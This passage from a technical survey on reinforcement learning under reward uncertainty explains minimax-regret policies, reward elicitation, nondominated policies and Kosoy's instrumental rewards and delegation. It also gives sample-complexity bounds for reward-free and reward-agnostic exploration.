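If the corners are few enough to list, the problem is a linear program over an occupancy measure μ and a number δ, which minimizes δ while keeping the regret of μ at every corner at or below δ. Classes with too many corners to list need another method. Regan and Boutilier interpret the three stages of the definition (regret, its maximum over R, and the minimum over policies) as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an opponent then picks a reward function and an optimal policy for it to maximize the agent's loss.

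For maximin with uncertain transitions, researchers often split the problem into separate steps and work backwards. Regan and Boutilier doubt that this is possible for minimax regret, because the opponent could then give the same state and action one reward at one step and a different reward at the next. They instead use constraint generation, which begins with a short list of the opponent's possible replies:

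1. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against the replies on the list.
2. Find the reply from the whole of R that gives this policy the most regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the reply to the list and repeat.

In the running example, suppose the list starts with r1 and its best option, A. Step 1 gives the policy "always A", with a regret of 0. Step 2 finds that r2, with C as the comparison, gives this policy a regret of 0.3. With both replies on the list, step 1 gives the 70–30 mixture, with a regret of 0.21. No reply gives this mixture a higher regret, so the procedure stops. At every stage, the figure from step 1 is a lower bound on the minimax regret and the figure from step 2 is an upper bound, so a user who stops early has a limit on how far the current policy is from the best one.

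Step 1 is an ordinary linear program, but step 2 is hard because the opponent must choose a reward function and a comparison policy together, and the loss multiplies one by the other. Regret is convex in r, so the worst case is at a corner, but a corner can have higher regret than its neighbours without having the highest regret overall. Regan and Boutilier handle step 2 with a mixed-integer program, where some variables must be 0 or 1, and found it feasible only for small MDPs. When they let these variables take fractional values, the computation became far faster and the average error in minimax regret stayed well under 10%.

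Other methods face the same difficulty. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The result concerns classes described by constraints such as intervals, where a short description can produce an enormous number of corners. Maximin is much easier to compute on the same classes, because value is linear in r and the opponent does not need to find a comparison policy.

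### Asking about the rewards that matter

If the minimax regret is too large, the designer can shrink the class by asking the user about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier study questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval for r(s, a), so either answer halves the interval. They compare two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest interval. The other weights each interval's width by how often the state and action occur under the current policy or the opponent's comparison policy, since a reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the current worst case.

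They tested these rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. Each reward had a random interval around its true value, and the program used the true values to answer the questions. With minimax regret and the weighted rule, the worst-case regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it. At the end, the total width of the intervals was still 67.8% of the original. Asking about the widest intervals cut this figure to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. So an agent can be guaranteed zero regret while most of the uncertainty about its reward function remains.

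Regan and Boutilier also paired the weighted rule with maximin policies. After the first few questions, the procedure based on regret secured a higher worst-case value than the one based on maximin, even though maximin optimises worst-case value. This is probably because the maximin procedure uses questions on rewards that affect all good policies alike. Learning such a reward raises the value the agent can be sure of but doesn't help it choose among them.

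The regret procedure again did better than the maximin procedure in a simulated data centre with two servers, three demand levels and three units of resource to allocate. The simulation had 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret procedure's questions covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs on average, against 68% for the maximin procedure. All these results assume correct answers. A single wrong answer can remove the true reward function from the class, and the guarantee then no longer covers it.

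### Nondominated policies

Step 2 is easier if the opponent has few comparison policies to consider. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. The opponent can ignore all other policies, because regret compares the agent's policy with an optimal one. For each nondominated policy, one can solve a small linear program to find the reward function under which it beats the agent's policy by the most. Xu and Mannor also proved that some mixture of nondominated policies achieves the minimax regret, so the agent can ignore all other policies too.

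Across all mixtures of r1 and r2, A is optimal when r2 has a weight of at most 0.7, and C is optimal when the weight is at least 0.7. B is never optimal, so it is dominated. No single option beats B under both r1 and r2, but a randomised policy that picks A 30% of the time and C otherwise does. It scores 0.51 against B's 0.5 under r1, and 0.21 against 0.2 under r2. An agent that cannot randomise cannot use this policy and may need a dominated one. For example, when r2 is tripled, B is still dominated, but it is the best single option in the worst case.

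The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on the dimension of the reward class, which is the number of parameters needed to specify a reward function in it. When Regan and Boutilier fixed this dimension at a small value and raised the number of states from 4 to 64, the average number of nondominated policies grew only from about 3 to 11. When they instead fixed the number of states at 64 and raised the dimension from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, the averages were about 2, 10, 760 and 6,100. The time to find them all rose from about a second to more than 21 hours.

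*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents a faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each one is optimal in its own convex region of the reward class, and these regions tile the class. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each of its boundaries into the neighbouring regions, and continues until it has visited them all. Its running time grows linearly with the number of nondominated policies, which made it orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method in the paper's experiments.

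A partial list of policies is often sufficient. Suppose that, for every r in R, the best policy on the list has a value within ε of the optimum. Regan and Boutilier prove that using the list gives a policy whose worst-case regret is at most 2ε above the minimax regret. This bound can be tightened to ε, because the partial list understates each regret by at most ε and never overstates it. In MDPs with 256 states, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%.

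The list can also change as the user answers questions, because the answers rule out some reward functions, and policies that were optimal only for those become dominated. Regan and Boutilier apply this idea, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, to a model of a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands.

Regan and Boutilier kept fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, so that each computation took at most about a second. With a fixed list of policies, the guaranteed regret stopped falling after 40 questions, at about 18% of its initial level. When the program dropped dominated policies and added new ones while waiting for each answer, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, or five for each of the 12 unknown reward parameters.

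### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the uncertainty ends shortly before the agent acts, but too late to design and approve a new policy. For example, a rescue team may learn only on arrival which roads are blocked, and it can train for only a few plans in advance. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues ask how low the worst-case regret can be if the designer prepares k policies and later uses whichever is best for the true MDP. With k = 1, this is the fixed-policy problem. In the running example with r1 and r2, the best single option has a worst-case regret of 0.3, while preparing both A and C reduces it to zero.

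Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for finite sets of MDPs and deterministic policies, even when k = 1. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. They build one MDP per clause and one state per variable. In each state, the agent sets the variable to true or false. If this satisfies the MDP's clause, the agent earns a reward of 1 (ignoring discounting). Otherwise, it moves on to the next variable. Any single clause can be satisfied, so the best value in each MDP is 1. A policy has zero regret in every MDP exactly when its assignment satisfies every clause, so an efficient method for minimax regret would also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

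These MDPs differ in their transitions, and the proof relies on deterministic policies. Neither this result nor Xu and Mannor's applies when the reward functions form a short explicit list, the transitions are shared, and policies can be randomised. The linear program over corners solves that case efficiently.

KAPS, the algorithm of Lutz and colleagues, searches over ways to divide the MDPs into k groups and over policies for each group, and skips any branch that provably cannot beat the best solution so far. With k = 1 and a five-minute limit, it matched or beat all other methods on 11 of 13 test problems and came within 0.01 of the best on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for the earlier exact method. On a simulated taxi problem with unreliable passengers, its worst-case regret was 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the next-best method.

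Adding a second policy brought the largest improvement on every benchmark. It eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in a problem of crossing a frozen lake with holes in unknown places. Further policies brought smaller gains. The benchmarks used small sets of MDPs, mostly with 5 to 20 in each, so the results don't show that two policies are nearly enough for a class with many dissimilar reward functions. Randomising might also provide part of the gain, but Lutz and colleagues leave that to future work.

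For cases where a person makes the final choice, *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recommends a set of actions in each state. The sets are as large as possible, provided that every policy that keeps to them has a regret of at most a chosen limit under every model. With r1 and r2 and a limit of 0.5, it recommends A and B. The person can then choose between them for reasons that no reward function in the class captures, and the guarantee still holds.

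## Reward classes for which no guarantee is possible

The fixed policies of the previous section get no information about the reward function. An agent that learns while it acts can often do much better, as in the earlier example with r1 and r3. But for some reward classes learning doesn't help, however long the agent acts.

### Rewards that leave no trace

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with only two hypotheses. The agent starts in a state with reward 1/2 and can press one of two buttons, plus or minus. Each press leads to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one. Under the other, the buttons are swapped. All states look the same to the agent, and it never sees its reward. No mistake is permanent, because pressing the correct button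 leads straight to the good state from any state.

Since the agent sees nothing except its own actions, the two hypotheses amount to two reward functions, one that pays for pressing plus and one that pays for pressing minus. Let p be the probability that the agent presses plus at some step. This probability is the same under both hypotheses, because the agent's observations are the same. The press earns an expected p at the next step if plus is right and 1 − p if minus is right, which add up to 1. An agent that knew the right button would earn 1 in each case, or 2 in total. So every press adds 1, before discounting, to the sum of the two regrets:

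Reg(π, plus) + Reg(π, minus) = γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

At least one of the regrets is therefore γ/(2(1 − γ)) or more. For γ = 0.99 this is 49.5, while the best possible value is 99.5. Pressing buttons at random has exactly this regret under both hypotheses, so no learning algorithm has a lower worst-case regret than random pressing.

A designer might replace the hidden reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen, to avoid the problem. Kosoy points out that this preserves the expected value of every policy but not the Bayesian regret. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected reward is always 1/2, so every policy has a value of 50 and no regret. The regret is zero only because the policy used for comparison is no longer chosen with knowledge of which button is right.

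Rewards that the agent rarely sees are a milder problem. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can push a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see its rewards but carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rewarding cell with monitoring off, since the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it, but the agent must first push the button to learn this policy. Sparse rewards are zero on most steps, but they are a different problem because the agent sees those zeros.

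*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem of this kind solvable if some policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent cannot tell apart, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of them. Kosoy's two-button problem is unsolvable, but it is not hopeless, because a policy that alternates between the buttons is optimal under neither hypothesis.

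According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), even one reward that the agent can never observe rules out a guarantee of converging to an optimal policy. This is true only if the hidden reward could change which policy is optimal. For example, it couldn't if another option is known to give the maximum reward.

As a fallback, the same paper sets all never-observable rewards to their minimum and looks for the optimal policy under the resulting reward function. It calls this policy minimax-optimal, but in the terms used here it is a maximin policy. Lowering a reward cannot raise a policy's value, so this reward function is the worst case for all policies at once.

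Suppose one option pays a known 0.4 and another pays a hidden amount between 0 and 1. The maximin policy always takes the known option, so its regret is 0.6 per round if the hidden reward is 1. The minimax-regret policy takes the hidden option 60% of the time, which limits its regret to 0.24 per round on average. Experience doesn't lower either policy's worst-case regret because the agent never observes the hidden reward, even after choosing that option.

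### Classes that are too rich to search

A guarantee can also be impossible when the agent observes rewards without noise. Russo and Van Roy describe a bandit problem in which the options are all the numbers between 0 and 1. One unknown number θ gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. If θ is drawn uniformly, the agent's first T choices cover at most T of infinitely many points, so the chance that any of them is θ is zero. The Bayesian regret over T rounds is therefore T, the maximum. Worst-case regret is never smaller than Bayesian regret, so it is also T.

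With n options instead of infinitely many, search eventually works. An agent that tries the options in random order, without repeats, fails (n − 1)/2 times on average before it finds the right one, or 500 times with 1,001 options. No algorithm does better on average if all options are equally likely to be the right one. The average regret per round falls to zero, but it becomes small only after the number of rounds far exceeds n.

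Predicting rewards is easy in the same class. Russo and Van Roy note that if an option is chosen at random, always predicting a reward of 0 is wrong only one time in n. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how hard prediction is in a class, is 1 however large n is. Their own measure, the eluder dimension, reflects how hard it is for the agent to infer the rewards of untried options, and it equals n here.

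A class with infinitely many reward functions can still allow a guarantee. Suppose the reward for option a is instead 1 − |a − θ|, again with one reward function for every θ between 0 and 1. Trying option 0 gives a reward of 1 − θ, which reveals θ, so the total regret is at most 1 however long the agent acts. The obstacle in Russo and Van Roy's class is that the agent learns almost nothing about the other options from a failure.

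The problems therefore need different remedies. In the two-button problem, the designer must either give the agent more information or restrict what the reward can depend on. Showing the agent its reward, for example, would solve the problem after one press. This would not help in Russo and Van Roy's problem, where the agent already sees its reward. That problem requires a restriction on how the rewards of different options are related.

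### Rewards defined by possible observations

Kosoy takes the second course, because she thinks agents can reasonably care about things they don't perceive. Someone in Dominica who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation will probably never see the person whose life the money saves, but could in principle find out how people in Africa are doing. In the two-button problem, however, no experiment could distinguish the good state from the bad one. Kosoy compares caring about which state is real to valuing the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to the world.

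Her remedy is to attach rewards to states that are defined by their observable consequences. She calls these instrumental states and builds them up recursively:

1. If the agent looks zero steps ahead, there is only one instrumental state, since it has nothing to observe.
2. If the agent looks n + 1 steps ahead, an instrumental state specifies, for each action, the probability of each observation and the n-step instrumental state that follows it.
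3. A full instrumental state specifies these probabilities for every number of steps, with the shorter forecasts agreeing with the longer ones.

Any two different instrumental states differ in the probability of some sequence of observations under some policy, so the agent can tell them apart statistically, given enough samples from each. In the two-button problem there is only one possible observation, so the good, bad and starting states are all the same instrumental state. A reward function on instrumental states has to give them the same reward, so the two hypotheses no longer conflict.

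Suppose a box has two levers, and pulling either one may produce a beep. If the agent looks one step ahead, two numbers describe the box: the probability p of a beep from the first lever and the probability q of a beep from the second. The instrumental states then form a square with p on one axis and q on the other.

An instrumental reward function is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Affine means that the reward of a mixture of states is the average of their rewards, weighted as in the mixture. For the box, 0.2 + 0.6p + 0.2q is affine but p² is not. Under p², a box that always beeps is worth 1 and one that never beeps is worth 0, so a fair coin toss between them should be worth 0.5. But with a single pull, the agent cannot distinguish this lottery from a box with p = 0.5, which is worth 0.25 under p². The reward would again depend on something the agent could not observe.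 Continuity means that what happens beyond n steps matters less and less as n grows.

Kosoy's first theorem shows that this definition is equivalent to one based on experiments. An experiment is a policy that stops with probability 1 in every environment. A fixed rule then scores the result. For every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1, some experiment with scores between −2 and 2 has an expected score equal to the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, the expected score of any experiment with a bounded scoring rule is an instrumental reward function.

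The box shows how to construct the experiment. To estimate 0.2 + 0.6p + 0.2q, the agent pulls the first lever with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. It scores 1 for a beep and 0.2 for silence. The expected score is

0.75(0.2 + 0.8p) + 0.25(0.2 + 0.8q) = 0.2 + 0.6p + 0.2q.

Each lever's probability is proportional to how much the reward depends on it. For longer forecasts, the agent repeats this at every step. When the reward function depends on the infinite future, Kosoy approximates it by a function of finitely many steps and adds a series of ever smaller corrections, each also depending on finitely many steps. The agent picks one term of the series at random, with larger terms more likely, and runs the finite experiment for that term. Scaling up the score compensates for the skipped terms, so scores can fall outside the range of the reward.

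The score is right on average, but a single result can be far from the true reward. The experiment may also destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an agent that values paperclips, outside a closed box of scrap metal. Clippy can use levers to control machinery that shapes the metal, but the sounds from inside give only hints about the results. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin whatever it has made. To keep any paperclips, Clippy must leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it never sees the ones it keeps. It can still learn which lever movements work by occasionally looking in and losing the results.

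### The cost of testing for rewards

To derive a regret bound, Kosoy considers an agent that sees which state it is in but does not know what the state means. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see their colours, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. The agent knows the rule that turns physical facts into rewards, but not the transition probabilities, which determine how each ball behaves on the scales. Each hypothesis about the transitions therefore implies a reward function on the visible states, and a class of these hypotheses implies a reward class R.

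Kosoy multiplies values by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1. Her second theorem states that, for any prior on the hypotheses, some family of policies has a Bayesian regret that, as γ approaches 1, is at most a universal constant times the cube root of

(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)).

The bound has four ingredients:

- t is the longest expected time that the experiment takes to estimate a reward, over all starting states and environments.
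- τ is the largest bias span of any hypothesis, which is the most total reward that an optimal agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, in the limit of a long horizon.
- D₁, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension of R, measures how quickly the number of reward functions needed to approximate all of R grows as the approximation becomes finer. It is zero for a finite class.
- D₂, a variant of the eluder dimension, is the length of the longest sequence of states in which the earlier rewards never pin down the next one. It is at most the number of states.

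The quantity t must be finite, but the first theorem does not ensure this, because an experiment can be certain to stop and still have no limit on its expected length. Kosoy proves that a suitable experiment exists if the influence of later observations on the reward shrinks geometrically with time.

In each episode, the agent picks a hypothesis by posterior sampling and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It runs the experiment once after each episode. Episodes have random lengths, averaging T steps, so any step may be followed by an experiment. The agent therefore cannot systematically miss the states where it is most uncertain about the reward.

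A rough calculation explains the cube root. Each experiment loses the agent up to about t in rewards and τ in position, so the loss from testing is about (τ + t)/T per step. Over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the agent runs about 1/((1 − γ)T) experiments. Errors in its reward estimates then lose it about √(D(1 − γ)T ln(1/(1 − γ))) per step, where D combines the two dimensions. Longer episodes reduce the loss from testing but increase the loss from errors, because the agent runs fewer experiments. The best T makes the two losses roughly equal, and solving for it gives the cube root.

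Suppose τ + t is 10, D is 4 and all constants are 1. With an effective horizon of a million steps, the best average episode length is about 122 steps, and each of the two regret terms is about 0.08 per step. With a billion steps, episodes last about 1,060 steps and each term is about 0.009. A horizon a thousand times as long reduces regret by a factor of about nine.

If the agent sees its rewards, it needs no experiments. Kosoy's earlier essay *dimensional regret without resets* proves a bound for this case with a square root in place of the cube root. Ignoring logarithms, reducing regret tenfold then requires a horizon 100 times as long instead of 1,000 times.

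The agent also has to learn the transition probabilities, but the bound for hidden rewards does not include the dimensions of their class because the theorem describes only the limit as γ approaches 1. The full expression in the proof also contains a square-root term for learning the transitions, which becomes negligible next to the cube-root term in that limit. But its ratio to the cube-root term shrinks only as the sixth root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). With a horizon of a million steps, the transition term is still larger if its coefficient is more than about 6.5 times the other's. Kosoy warns that the transition term may be significant in practice, because the dimensions of the transition class can grow with the number of states, which may be exponentially large in realistic models.

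The theorem bounds the average regret over a prior. If the class is finite and every hypothesis has positive probability, this also bounds the worst-case regret. If the class is infinite, the same policy could have high regret under hypotheses whose total probability is very small.

### Rewards that depend on the past

The sorting robot's reward depends on the visible state as well as on what would happen next. Kosoy also considers semi-instrumental reward functions, which can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment, but only if it remembers the history.

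This extra freedom means that any policy, however foolish, is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward function, for example one that gives a reward of 1 as long as every past action agrees with the policy. An agent that maximises some semi-instrumental reward function could therefore behave in any way at all. For this reason, Kosoy considers purely instrumental reward functions a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

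A fixed policy also cannot guarantee good performance when the reward class contains every semi-instrumental reward function. For each history, the reward function can assign 1 to the action that the policy is least likely to take and 0 to the others. With two actions, the policy then receives at most half of the available reward.

### Traps, destruction and advisors

The regret bound requires τ to be finite, which rules out traps (irreversible mistakes like the fatal first moves mentioned earlier). *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with visible rewards. One action keeps the agent in a state with a reward of 1 per step, and the other moves it permanently to a state with a reward of 0. A second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. However the agent chooses its first action, it has at least a 50% chance of losing all later rewards in one of the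 two environments.

Many regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Others compare the agent only with what it could still achieve at the start of each episode, so a trap it has already entered no longer counts against it. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for such bounds eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for a spacecraft or in surgery.

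The agent's own destruction is usually a trap, and it also creates a problem for instrumental rewards. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. Modeling the robot's destruction as a special observation that repeats forever makes all situations after the destruction the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward whether or not the person survives.

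One could instead assume that the robot keeps observing the world without being able to affect it, but Kosoy considers this too fragile to ensure reasonable behaviour. Another option is to require only the best average reward under a prior. This would allow unobservable rewards, but it would give no guarantee for particular environments, and computing the best policy would be intractable.

A more promising approach is to let the agent delegate some actions to an advisor. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long term. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor that acts at random meets these conditions, so the agent could not ensure low regret by always delegating.

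The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and drops those that become improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates and learns from what the advisor does. Its regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long reduces the bound on regret tenfold and requires about ten times as many delegations.

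This theorem assumes a known reward function. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes an earlier result for rewards that only the advisor can see, but that result requires the optimal action to be the one the advisor is most likely to take. Kosoy also admits that even the weaker assumption, that the advisor avoids traps, is unrealistic for humans. An advisor that can already avoid every catastrophe is a poor model of people who want an AI system to help prevent catastrophes.

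Combining delegation with instrumental rewards might solve the bodyguard's problem, since the advisor's actions could show the robot which sacrifices are worthwhile. Kosoy thinks a regret bound is plausible if the experiments for estimating rewards are known to be safe, but she leaves the proof to future work.

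## Exploring before the reward function is known

An agent that never learns anything about its rewards may have no useful guarantee, but in many applications the rewards are unknown only at first. A designer can let the agent explore and choose a reward function later. This approach requires the exploration guarantee defined earlier, in which one data set must yield ε-optimal policies for every reward function in the class R. The agent only has to learn the transition probabilities, because the designer gives the planner the exact reward function.

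The number of episodes this takes depends on R. With S states, A actions and horizon H, the number needed for a single reward function grows as H³SA/ε² when ε is small. For a list of reward functions, it grows only logarithmically with the list's length. For the class of all reward functions with values between 0 and 1, it grows as H³S²A/ε². In an environment with 100 states, covering this whole class therefore takes about 100 times as many episodes as covering one reward function.

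### Gathering data that suits any reward function

Jin and colleagues introduced the problem in 2020 as "reward-free exploration". Solving it is useful because a designer who adjusts the reward function by trial and error may otherwise have to gather new data for every version. Good methods already existed for computing a policy from a fixed data set, but they need data that covers the environment well. Acting at random does not ensure such coverage, because a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant state.

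Some states are hard to reach often under any policy, so the agent cannot learn every transition probability accurately. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, and they choose δ = ε/(2SH²). With S = 100, H = 20 and ε = 1, this is 1 in 80,000. The agent can ignore all other states because any policy reaches one of them at a given step with probability at most Sδ, and a mistake there loses at most H in reward. Over H steps, the total loss is at most H²Sδ, which is ε/2.

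Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state s and step h, create an artificial reward function that pays 1 for being in s at step h and nothing otherwise. A policy's value is then its probability of being in s at step h, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to get there.
2. Keep all the policies that this algorithm tried, but change each one to pick its action at random in state s at step h.
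3. Pick a policy at random from the combined pool, run it for one episode and record what happens. Repeat this N times.
4. Estimate each transition probability as the fraction of visits to a state-action pair that led to a given next state.
5. When the designer reveals r, compute the best policy for r in the estimated MDP, for example by working backwards from the last step.

The policies that step 2 keeps for a significant state reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy. Picking actions at random divides this fraction by A, and mixing the policies for all states and steps divides it by a further SH. The data therefore includes every action in every significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as data from any other policy would.

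With enough data, the value of every policy in the estimated MDP is within ε of its true value, whatever the reward function. The policy from step 5 then has a regret of at most 2ε, because the truly optimal policy's value is at most ε lower in the estimated MDP than in the true one, the policy from step 5 is at least as good in the estimated MDP, and its true value is at most ε below its estimated value. This bound holds for any number of reward functions, including ones that the designer picks after seeing how earlier policies behaved.

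Jin and colleagues prove that about H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes are enough, where the second term is for learning to reach all the states. That term is called lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it can be very large. It arises because the algorithm solves a separate learning problem for each state and step, or 2,000 problems in the example.

Ridel and Cohen replace these problems with a single one. Suppose that the agent knew the transitions and chose the occupancy measure μ* that maximises Σ log μ_h(s, a), a sum that penalises very rare visits heavily. At the maximum, moving slightly towards the occupancy measure of any other policy π cannot increase the sum. The slope in that direction is

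Σ (μ_π − μ*)/μ* = Σ μ_π/μ* − SAH,

so the ratios μ_π/μ* add up to at most SAH for every policy π. One policy can therefore cover the environment well enough for all the others.

The agent does not know the transitions, so it can only approximate μ*. In each episode, the algorithm assigns every state-action pair an artificial reward of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of earlier visits at that step and c is a constant, so rarely visited pairs get larger rewards. An online learning method updates the policy after each episode, and the agent then gathers the data using the average of these policies. This reduces the lower-order term to H⁴S²A/ε, which is 80 million times smaller than the earlier one in the example.

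### Where the extra factor of S comes from

Any difference between a policy's values in the estimated and true MDPs comes from errors in predicting the value of the next state. Let V be the vector of values of the S possible next states. The agent's estimate of the next state's expected value differs from the truth by (P̂ − P)V, where P̂ and P are the estimated and true distributions of the next state. Adding up these errors along the policy's path gives the total error in its value.

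The size of the error depends on whether V was fixed before the agent gathered the data. Suppose that an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If V assigns 20 to a fixed half of the states and 0 to the others, the estimated average is typically off by about 0.25. Now suppose that an opponent looks at the data and assigns 20 to the states that occurred more often than expected and 0 to the others. The small errors then all have the same sign, and the estimate is off by about 2.5.

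The error is larger by a factor of ten, the square root of the number of states. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so the agent needs about 100 times as many samples to protect itself against the opponent.

A covering argument turns this into a proof. For one fixed V with values between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error after n samples to

H√(ln(2/p)/(2n)),

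except with probability p. To make the limit hold for M different vectors at once, one can allow each a failure probability of p/M. This replaces ln(2/p) with ln(2M/p), so the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of M.

A finite set of vectors can approximate the infinitely many possible ones. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) uses a set of at most (3H/η)^S vectors such that every vector with values between 0 and H is within η of one of them. Replacing V with its nearest neighbour in this set changes the estimated and true averages by at most η each, so the error grows by at most 2η. The extra S arises because the logarithm of the set's size is at most S ln(3H/η).

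With p = 0.05, H = 20, S = 100 and η = 0.1, the logarithm is 3.7 for one vector, 10.6 for a thousand vectors and about 643 for the set that covers them all. Protecting a thousand vectors therefore takes about three times as many samples as protecting one, and protecting every vector takes about 170 times as many. The last figure exceeds S = 100 because of the factor ln(3H/η), which the Õ notation leaves out.

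The two factors of S in the bound of Jin and colleagues have different origins. One comes from the covering argument, which gives a squared prediction error of about H²S/N on average over the data. The other arises because another policy may visit the same states up to 2SAH times as often as the data-gathering policies do, so its squared error can be larger by that factor. Taking the square root and adding up H steps gives a total error of about √(H⁵S²A/N), which falls below ε after about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. If the predictions had to be accurate for only one vector per step, the same calculation would give H⁵SA/ε².

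### Why no algorithm can avoid it

No algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case, because Jin and colleagues construct environments in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes.

The first is a single state in which each of A actions leads to one of 2n final states. All the transition probabilities are close to 1/(2n), but each action makes some final states slightly more likely than others. A reward function can assign any values to the final states, so the agent must know which ones each action makes more likely. Learning this takes on the order of nA/ε² episodes.

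The second part places n copies of this problem at the ends of a branching tree, with n proportional to S. A reward function can give reward for visiting one particular copy, so a good policy must go there and choose well. The agent doesn't know which copy will matter, so it must learn all n of them, and the requirement rises to n²A/ε². Finally, the agent stays in its final state and collects the reward at each remaining step. A mistake then loses about H times as much reward, which multiplies the requirement by H².

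The transitions in this construction are the same at every step. If they can differ from step to step, the requirement grows by another factor of H, as Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Ridel and Cohen proved the conjecture in 2026 by letting the agent wait at the root of the tree. Under their reward functions, the agent earns reward for waiting until a particular step and then going to a particular copy, and leaving at any other time reduces its reward by at least 1. Because the transitions change with time, the agent must learn about nH separate problems instead of n.

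The resulting lower bound is on the order of H³S²A/ε², for ε up to the smaller of 1/5 and H/48. It matches an upper bound that Ménard and colleagues proved in 2021, so the amount of exploration needed to cover all reward functions is now known up to constant and logarithmic factors.

### A finite list of reward functions

The proof of the lower bound uses a number of reward functions that is exponential in S. Jin and colleagues therefore left open whether fewer episodes are enough if the designer has a single reward function in mind but reveals it only later. Li and colleagues prove that fewer are enough, both for a single reward function and for a list whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. They call this case "reward-agnostic exploration" and show that it takes about H³SA/ε² episodes if ε is small. An agent needs about this many episodes even if it knows its one reward function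 from the start.

The saving depends on the planner working backwards, computing the values for step h + 1 before it uses the estimated transitions at step h. If the designer fixed r before the agent explored, these values are statistically independent of the errors at step h. To ensure this, Ridel and Cohen subsample the data so that the samples for different steps are independent. The agent then has to control the estimation error for only one value vector per step for each reward function on the list.

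The planner must also avoid policies that look good only because of estimation errors. Ridel and Cohen, following Li and colleagues, subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each state-action pair, with larger penalties for pairs the agent has rarely tried. With high probability, the planner never overestimates the value of its own policy. Its regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path of the truly optimal policy, so errors elsewhere in the environment don't affect this bound.

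This guarantee does not cover a designer who looks at the data or the agent's behaviour and then revises the reward function. The revised function may depend on the errors in the data, as the opponent's choice does in the example above. Designers who work by trial and error therefore need a guarantee for a class of reward functions that contains every revision they might make.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) gave the first upper bound for finite lists. Its algorithm, UCBZero, adds a bonus for trying each state-action pair, and the bonus shrinks with each visit. For each pair, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate of the total bonus it could collect from there on. It always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it heads for unfamiliar parts of the environment even if they are several steps away. Afterwards, the algorithm replays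 the recorded episodes once for each of N tasks, using that task's rewards.

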